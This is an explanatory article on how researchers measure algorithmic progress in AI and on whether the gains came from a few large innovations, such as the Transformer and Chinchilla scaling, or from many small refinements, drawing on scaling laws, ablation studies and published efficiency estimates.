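# Did progress in AI algorithms come from individual insights or from incremental improvements?

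## What does the question ask?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence means improving methods so that a system can reach the same performance with less computation. It differs from hardware progress, which makes each arithmetic operation cheaper, and from bigger budgets, which buy more operations. For language models, better methods seem to cut the computation needed for a given ability several-fold each year, according to a review in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, though published estimates vary very widely. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field, and the newsletter's posts give their writers' own views.

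Researchers disagree about where this gain came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ask whether advances are "driven by a series of small improvements, or a few large ones". People often also argue about whether particular scientists made the difference, or whether faster computers and more data would have made existing ideas succeed. Separating these disputes requires some knowledge of how training works and the units researchers use to measure gains.

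### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next.

The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. To train the network, a program feeds a batch of examples through it, compares its output with the text that actually followed, and computes the loss, a number that measures the size of the error. The program then works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly. A large model goes through these steps many thousands of times. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the result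 as a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor of a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of using what this process produces.

Four things determine how well the loop works. The architecture specifies which of the network's units connect to each other, and how. The optimizer is the rule that adjusts the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer in common use, changes each weight in proportion to its estimated effect on the loss. The popular Adam optimizer also scales each weight's step using a running record of earlier estimates. Data supplies the examples, and so limits which regularities the network can learn. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, counted in FLOP.

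For language models, training compute is commonly approximated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A network with one billion weights and a training text of 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The same compute could train a larger network on less text, or a smaller one on more, and finding the best split is a methodological problem. Researchers use the term training recipe for everything about training apart from architecture and data: the optimizer, the initial weights, the schedule for reducing the step size, and the measures that keep the network from memorizing examples.

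Two architectures come up throughout this history. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network from the 1990s, processes text one step at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. It was standard for language before 2017. The Transformer, which dates from 2017, processes all positions of a text in parallel through attention, an operation that computes how much each word should draw on the others. Current language models are built on the Transformer.

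### Loss and scaling laws

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Studies of algorithmic progress most often measure the model's loss at the end of that stage, on text it has not seen before. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing at random among seven words. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

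Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. A simple scaling law for compute has the form

loss = irreducible loss + a·C^(−b)

Here C is training compute. The irreducible loss is the part that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The constant a scales the rest of the loss, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

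In language models, b is small. Gundlach and colleagues measured it at 0.093 in their experiments. At that value, ten times more compute removes only about 19% of the reducible loss, the part above the floor, and halving that loss takes roughly 1,700 times more compute. An earlier study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, gave a b of 0.154, at which halving takes about 90 times more. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the formula as a local empirical model that holds over some range rather than a universal theorem.

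### Measuring what an idea is worth

Because extra compute lowers the loss so predictably, other kinds of improvement can be measured in compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain by comparing the performance of two models with the same training compute C, one with a new technique and one without. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is the estimated compute that the old approach would need to match the model with the technique. If the old approach would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

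Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for techniques that developers add after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it also applies to new architectures and optimizers. Researchers often multiply the gain by the actual training compute to get "effective compute". If a lab switches to a 3× better method and trains with the same amount of compute, its effective compute triples.

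Under the scaling law, these multipliers can be large even when the change in loss looks small. Suppose b is 0.1 and a new method lowers the constant a by 10%. The old method then needs (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9, times as much compute to reach the same loss, and this factor is the same at every budget. A method that changes b has no single multiplier, because its advantage varies with the amount of compute.

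A compute-equivalent gain is specific to the comparison used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times more training, since learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, while extra training helps with nearly everything. The gain can also depend on the direction of the comparison. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* discusses whether to measure the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results, or the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 results. Some valuable work barely affects this measure. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a faster way of running the attention operation on graphics chips, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations.

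The word "algorithmic" is also a problem, because many estimates apply it to all improvement that greater compute doesn't explain, including improvement from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, wants forecasters to use three terms (compute, algorithms and data), and Epoch AI agrees that "algorithmic" is probably a misnomer.

Once several improvements each have a multiplier, one can ask how much of the total belongs to each. Multipliers do not add, but their logarithms do. The log share of an improvement is the logarithm of its own gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. Take an invented case in which three improvements bring gains of 10×, 2× and 1.5×, which multiply to 30×:

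| Improvement | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | 10× | 1.00 | 68% |
| Better optimizer | 2× | 0.30 | 20% |
| Better step schedule | 1.5× | 0.18 | 12% |
| All three | 30× | 1.48 | 100% |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the Transformer's gain at about 7× and the total gain from algorithms over nine years at about 20,000×. The Transformer's log share is therefore log(7)/log(20,000), or roughly 20%. Gundlach and colleagues arrive at 72% for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, largely because they let the gain grow with compute. Both shares are calculated the same way, so their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the multipliers.

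It also assumes that the separate gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes one at a time and then combined them. They measured a gain of 7.9× over an LSTM from the combination, but multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×.

### Three questions that run together

Log shares are relevant to whether the gains were few and large or many and small. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that frontier companies frequently find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and every once in a while about 10× (quoted in Byrnes 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). On a logarithmic scale, one 10× gain equals nearly thirteen gains of 1.2×, so his description doesn't settle the question without a count of how many small improvements a company finds for each large one. Byrnes suspects that some of the small improvements are double-counted,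 because work that only keeps new chips running efficiently is counted as algorithmic progress.

A separate question is whether an idea depended on one person or group, or whether several found it, or came close, at about the same time. The size of an improvement can't settle this, because a dozen laboratories might have been able to find a 10× improvement, while a 1.2× improvement might have required someone with very unusual knowledge. The evidence has to come from the history of who published what and when, and how long an idea went unused.

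Another part of the question is whether researchers lacked ideas or lacked computing power and data. If they already had the right ideas, old methods should do well with modern computers and large data sets. If ideas were the limit, a modern computer would have been little help to researchers in 1990.

Different readings of the question can give different answers for the Transformer. It was a single large gain over the LSTM, but its components came from several groups. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had used attention for translation in 2014, inside a recurrent network, and the shortcut connections between its layers came from image recognition. Its full advantage also depended on new hardware, because a design that handles all positions at once suits chips that perform thousands of operations in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues found that its lead over the LSTM widened from about 8× to 29× as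 they moved to performance levels that take more compute to reach.

More hardware may even make the inventor easier to replace. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. It argues that at today's scale even a very badly implemented Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, since poor implementation might only reduce its advantage from 1,000× to 100×. These numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is sound for ideas whose advantage grows with compute, because it takes less skill to notice that such an idea works in a larger experiment.

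The correction to the original scaling laws is a more modest example. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger networks and comparatively little into more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. Byrnes suggests that the mistake survived for two years because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because exposing it required a series of expensive runs. If Byrnes is right, the field was short of compute, and the correction came soon after the mistake began to matter.

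Small refinements can be just as hard to separate from hardware. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that the main value of work on models between 2019 and 2025 may have been in making larger training runs possible, rather than in efficiency. As networks and computer clusters grow, training breaks down in new ways: the corrections to the weights explode or vanish, memory runs out, and runs become too slow to finish. Much research went into fixing these problems. Such a fix may show only a tiny compute-equivalent gain in a small experiment, yet make a run a thousand times larger possible.

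There are three broad views. People who stress insight think progress depends on a few rare, hard-to-replace ideas that change what a network can do. People who stress accumulation credit many modest improvements, few of them decisive alone, made by many people over a long time. People who stress scale think workable ideas were mostly available, or would soon have turned up, and that compute and data determined when they succeeded.

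People often hold a mix of these views. Byrnes describes an older debate between two schools. One holds that researchers who set out to do a particular thing in machine learning very quickly come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, except perhaps when the paradigm changes. The other expects a very large collection of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the record of language models favors the first school, but calls it weak evidence either way. The first school gives little credit to accumulated refinements, but its view is compatible with both rare insights and a dependence on hardware. Finding that small refinements added little would therefore not decide between those two explanations.

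## How fast have AI algorithms improved, and how is that measured?

Almost every published estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress is based on existing models. Researchers collect each model's performance, training compute and release date, then work out how quickly the field has learned to do more with the same compute. Some pick a level of performance and track how much compute successive models need to reach it. Others fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date.

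Studies often report progress as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a given performance falls by half. A halving time of 12 months means efficiency doubles each year, and one of 6 months means it quadruples.

### Fixing a level of performance

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses as its baseline AlexNet, the 2012 network whose success at recognizing photographs set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used its accuracy as the target. The correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 79.1% of the test photographs.

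Next they trained open-source versions of later networks, mostly with the recommended settings, and counted how many passes through the training pictures each one needed to match that score. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet (2018) 25 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half as many operations. The 44-fold fall from 2012 to 2019 means that the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend for computer chips, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

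The 44× figure depends on training decisions that have little to do with the networks' design. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its inventors had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown also replaced sudden drops in the step size with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency of a later network by 2–4× but barely changed its final accuracy.

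The choice of target can matter even more. Hernandez and Brown found a similar halving time, 17 months, for the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated halving times of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy (counting only the network's best guess) and 0.67 months for 88%. An old network can reach an easy target with enough compute, so little of the improvement is attributed to better methods. It may be unable to reach a hard target with any amount of compute, and then nearly all of the improvement looks algorithmic.

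The measurement also starts only when a system first reaches the target, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown think this omission is large. They guess that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, until it matched the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute. Progress was much faster in translation than in vision. The 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less compute.

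### Fitting an equation to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu used models at every level of accuracy, so they did not have to pick a target. They gathered the compute, data, date and accuracy of more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on effective compute and a similar measure, effective data. In the equation, better methods raise both by a constant percentage each year. Their best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

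They then calculated how much of the improvement between two networks came from methods, compute and data. The result depends on the order in which the three are changed, so they averaged over every possible order, which gives what economists call the Shapley value. Methods accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2016 network, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network trained on far more images.

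Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 language models with a reported perplexity on one of three standard test sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. About 231 of these models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the data the analysis needed. To keep a few papers from dominating, the team used at most three models from each, which removed about 50 more.

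Their starting point was the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which splits the reducible loss into a part due to limited model size and a part due to limited data. They multiplied both size and data by a factor for better methods:

loss = E + A/(N·e^(g(Y−Y₀)))^α + B/(D·e^(h(Y−Y₀)))^β

N is the number of weights, D the amount of training text in tokens, Y the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants. The growth rates g and h measure progress. If h is 0.7, for instance, a model published a year later needs half as much text for the same effect. Because compute is roughly 6·N·D, the two rates add, and the compute needed for the same performance halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

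The team compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The preferred version, which omits E because the data were too poor to estimate it, explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is an improvement of about 2.7× a year.

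Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, which the team rounded to 20,000× when calculating the Transformer's share. This total is an extrapolation, and the data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000×. Differences in the halving time compound, so over nine years the two ends of its confidence interval imply totals of about 190× and 17 million×.

Developers' compute budgets grew about a million-fold over the same years, so compute supplied slightly under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The Shapley calculation generally gives scale a larger share, attributing 60–95% of the performance gains to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to better methods. As in vision, the share from methods shrank over time, from 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to 5% between a 2018 Transformer and OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2. The team thinks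 the most likely reason is that spending on compute began growing faster, because they found no clear slowdown in the improvement of methods after the Transformer.

### When good methods and large budgets go together

The equation treats all models published on the same date as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this implausible. Some labs have better methods than others in the same year, and a lab that knows how good its methods are will consider that when deciding how much compute and data to use.

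Suppose the labs with the largest datasets also have the best methods, as one might expect of rich labs with strong engineering teams. The equation includes their data but not the quality of their methods, so it credits data with some of the gains that came from better methods. That leaves less for progress over time to explain, and the estimated pace of progress is too low. If labs with good methods instead collect less data because they can beat their rivals without it, the equation underestimates the effect of data and the estimated pace is too high.

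Whitfill points to one sign that the published estimate of progress is too high. Experiments that held methods constant found that β, the exponent for data, was around 0.37, while the fit in *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave about 0.04. The yearly rate of progress in using data is the time trend divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. If the whole estimate were off by that much, 2.7× a year would shrink to about 1.1×. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the gap to the range of compute in their sample, where competing scaling laws are hard to distinguish.

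Whitfill also simulated the problem with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true pace of 45% a year. The standard fit gave 16.5% a year when labs with more data tended to have better methods (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to have worse ones (−0.5). These estimates depend on how much labs differ from one another, which Whitfill had to assume. The direction of the error in the real data is unknown, so the headline figure is more uncertain, but it could be either too high or too low.

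### More recent estimates

One partial remedy is to measure the effect of compute among models that share the same methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first built a measure of ability that can track progress for longer than any single benchmark, since new models soon score near 100% on most benchmarks. From 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a common scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Researchers can use this scale to compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect them.

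They then assumed a simple relationship:

C = k·ln(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of LLaMA, a series of models from Meta. Each generation contains models of several sizes with the same data and training recipe, so differences in capability within a generation mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

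The estimated rate of improvement is very sensitive to k. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 alone gives 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20×. With statistical error, the range is 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all the models at once, the rate fell to 2.7× a year. They had expected a lower figure because newer models tend to combine more compute with better methods, so a pooled estimate attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

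They also fixed a capability level and tracked the training compute needed to reach it, and got estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. With so few models, a coincidence can greatly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a 5× improvement in a month, which compounds to more than 200 million× a year.

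Anson Ho, who worked on both language-model studies, reviewed the available estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. The estimates run from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error ranges. Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. As one example, Ho cites gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad knowledge test. That comparison implies 2–5× a year.

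Ho's guess is higher than most of the central estimates and is meant to include post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoning system. Developers publish little about how much compute this stage uses, so no existing estimate captures it fully, though it matters a good deal. Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, and found that with pretraining loss held fixed, their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). Estimates based on loss alone miss that improvement.

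The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, offers a cleaner measurement, though on a very small scale. Entrants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, with the same data and the same eight chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the total gain at about 30×. That is 1.6× a year over the seven years since GPT-2, or about 2.2× a year after a rough allowance for better data. Almost all the time saved since the contest began in 2024 came from using fewer operations. Some of the winning tricks probably work only at this size, and the contest can't show gains that appear only in large models.

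| Estimate | Subject | Approach | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Fixed performance | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | Fitted equation | 2.5× (1.4–8×) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | Fitted equation | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, mainly from 2023 | Effect of compute within model families | 6× (1–50×) |
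| Gundlach | One small language model, 2019–2026 | Fixed performance | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI | Language models, including post-training | Author's judgment | 10× (2–50×) |

### Why the estimate is a residual

Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 study in which Katja Grace examined how much of the progress in computer chess and Go came from software. Grace used published results to estimate how many rating points a doubling of hardware brings, calculated how much improvement Moore's law would explain, and attributed the rest, or residual, to software.

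Equations fitted to neural network results also measure algorithmic progress as a residual. The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* represents methods only by publication date, so its rates g and h include every improvement over time that larger models and datasets don't explain. Some of these improvements come from new architectures and optimizers, but others come from better data, which brought a larger gain than better models in Patel and Han's experiments (12× against 3.7×). The rates can also include changes in testing. Models predict text better when given more of the preceding text, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that longer contexts may have lowered the loss by 10–60% as much as all measured algorithmic progress did.

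The sample can't show which kind of efficiency improved. The combined effect of g and h differs reliably from zero, but neither does on its own. Versions of the equation in which α and β change over time also fit almost as well as the preferred one. The data are therefore compatible both with methods that save the same factor of compute at every scale and with methods that save more in larger runs. In the second case, part of the measured progress could come from applying an old idea in a larger run.

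The total gain doesn't show how many ideas produced it. A single 1,000× discovery and a thousand refinements of 0.7% each produce about the same gain, and if both take a decade, they have about the same average halving time. A large enough discovery might appear as a break in the trend, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for a change of pace at several dates. The pace differed markedly before and after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, but not around the other dates they tested. They don't regard this as strong evidence of a speed-up, and their sample was too small to detect weaker changes.

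Better data on loss still doesn't show whether progress came from one insight or many small improvements. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a faster fall in the loss of OpenAI's models since February 2026, which looks like a breakthrough on a graph. In the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models. If so, many modest improvements and a delayed increase in compute produced the sudden drop. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what went into each model, or running experiments that add and remove one method at a time.

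## Do a few innovations account for most of the gain?

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind to find out what could have made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the gain at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team tested refinements one by one, measured how LSTMs and Transformers improve with more compute, and extrapolated the results to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023. Two changes account for 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text.

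### Removing one refinement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or revert one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million weights and trained it on C4, a large collection of web text, using 20 tokens per weight. They swapped one component at a time for an older alternative and tried several learning rates, which set the size of each weight adjustment. They compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

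| Change | Purpose of the component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | The nonlinear function inside the units | 1.17× |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | Gives the network the order of the words | 1.44× |
| Normalizing before each operation, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| Layer normalization to RMSNorm | A simpler way to normalize | 1.09× |
| One common learning-rate schedule to another | Changes the step size during training | under 1.05× |
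| SGD to AdamW, a variant of Adam | Adjusts the weights | 1.67× |

These gains overlap. When the team reverted four components at once (the nonlinear function, the position encoding, the normalization and the schedule), the modern version was only 1.33× more efficient than the reverted one, although the separate gains multiply to 3.55×. The whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer had a measured gain of 7.9× and a predicted gain of 21.7×, and the overlap explains nearly all of that gap. Dividing each total by the corresponding gain for the four components leaves about 6× for the step from the LSTM to a 2017-style Transformer.

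Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, a single old component may do more harm in a modern Transformer than it did in its original setting, so testing components one at a time exaggerates their value. The exact overlap is uncertain, because the 1.33× comes from trends fitted to many runs, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7×.

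Other improvements were hard to test in such small models, so the team took estimates from published work. They credited better datasets with about 3×, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) with about 1.6×, and mixture of experts with about 2×. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks but uses only a few for each token, so it can have far more weights without needing proportionally more compute. With these included, the total for small models was 75.8×, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

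### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from methods that save more compute in larger runs. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes: modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers with the four older components, and LSTMs. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The team measured how the best learning rate changes with size for each kind of network, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the remaining loss.

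Suppose the reducible loss is a₁·C^(−b₁) for the old method and a₂·C^(−b₂) for the new one. If the new method uses compute C, the old method needs G times as much to reach the same loss:

a₁·(G·C)^(−b₁) = a₂·C^(−b₂)

Solving for G gives the compute-equivalent gain:

G = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₁) · C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out, so the gain is the same at every compute budget and the method is scale-invariant. If b₂ is larger than b₁, the new method's loss falls more steeply as compute increases, so its gain grows and the method is scale-dependent.

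The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. With these values, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is compute, so it more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage was already about 77× at 2017 compute budgets.

The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close enough to the modern one that the team treats the gain from later refinements as independent of scale. But even this small difference would roughly double that gain between the scale of the experiments and the compute budgets of 2023.

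Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that if everyone had switched to Transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, a study that attributes progress to the passing of time would still count the Transformer's growing advantage as new progress. A commenter on the post replies that such a study includes models of many sizes from each period, so it should show if later models are no better for the same compute, but adds that compute and date are so closely correlated in the data that the result is very noisy.

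### The Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent change is the switch to Chinchilla scaling. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that, for compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and found in three separate analyses that both exponents are close to 0.5. With ten times more compute, model size and the amount of text should therefore each grow about 3.2 times, rather than 5.5 and 1.8 times as under the old rule.

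Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and needed much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

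*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the original mistake to several details of the experiments and corrected them one at a time. Reproducing the old setup gave an exponent of 0.86 for model size. Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which are a large share of the computation in small models, lowered it to 0.70.

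Kaplan and colleagues had also used the same warmup, a period at the start of training when the learning rate slowly rises, for models of every size. Small models needed extra text to get through this period, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with compute. A shorter warmup for small models brought the exponent to 0.60. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the error to how the learning rate declines later in training, but fixing that only lowered the exponent to 0.57. Choosing the optimizer's settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.52, and to 0.50 on a second dataset. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, likewise trace much of the error to leaving some weights out of the count in small models.

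The mistake wastes a larger share of compute at larger scales. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the part of the loss due to limited text is B/D^0.28. If text grows only as C^0.27, this part shrinks as C^(−0.076), about half as fast as the reducible loss shrinks under the new rule, so large models become short of text. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23.

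It is debatable whether this was an innovation. The gain exists only because of the earlier error, and fixing it required careful measurement rather than a new idea about networks. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that developers followed the old rule before 2022 and the new one afterwards, though for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule it followed.

### Adding up the gains

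The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1× a year, and Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical budget in 2023. They calculate the gain from each change at that budget:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the old scaling rule | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Old scaling rule to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and other scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
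| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for the 88%. The team leaves data and tokenizers out of this total because the published estimates for them are very uncertain.

These figures come from the latest version of the paper; earlier versions, and articles based on them, give other totals. Epoch AI cites more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP, which looks like a close match for the 22,000× that the paper set out to explain. The latest total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of about 6.5, which better data, better tokenizers or many untested refinements might explain. Even if small refinements accounted for the whole shortfall, the two large changes would still make up about 72% of the full 22,000× on a logarithmic scale.

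Researchers with small budgets saw much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10^16 FLOP could be only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would bring over ten years. Using an earlier version of their paper, Forethought puts the total gain for 2017 to 2025 at 21,400× with the historical growth in compute, but only 155× with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

### Progress relative to an older method

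When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical in design but use more compute each year. The models' measured advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over a dense Transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, stays at 2×, so the second comparison shows no progress.

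Both numbers are correct. The 63% measures how much worse off developers would be if they still used LSTMs, not how quickly they are finding better methods. The dense Transformer is the more useful baseline for judging whether the gains came from a steady supply of new ideas, and the measured improvements over it up to 2023 are few and fairly small.

### Weak points in the estimate

The Transformer's 352× gain is extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. Anson Ho, who mostly accepts the paper's argument, writes in the Epoch AI review that it involves "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. He adds that the degree to which gains depend on scale might itself change at larger scales.

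Small errors in the exponents have large effects on the estimated total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. With the constant *a* held fixed instead, which also changes the predicted losses within the range they measured, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The shares are more stable. At 485×, the two large changes would still make up about 85% of the logarithm of the total gain.

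The LSTM's exponent could also be too low because of poor tuning. The team followed a strong 2017 recipe and checked some of its choices. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size tested, and turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But the team found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, while the field spent years learning to scale Transformers. They accept that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the gap. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve more steeply than LSTMs, but other studies found that architecture barely affects the exponent. If the Transformer had never appeared, researchers would probably not have used 10^22 FLOP to train an unimproved one-layer LSTM.

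Two choices may have made the Transformer look worse. The training sequences were only 128 tokens long, which left little use for attention's direct links between distant words. Counting operations also leaves out the time the Transformer saves on parallel chips.

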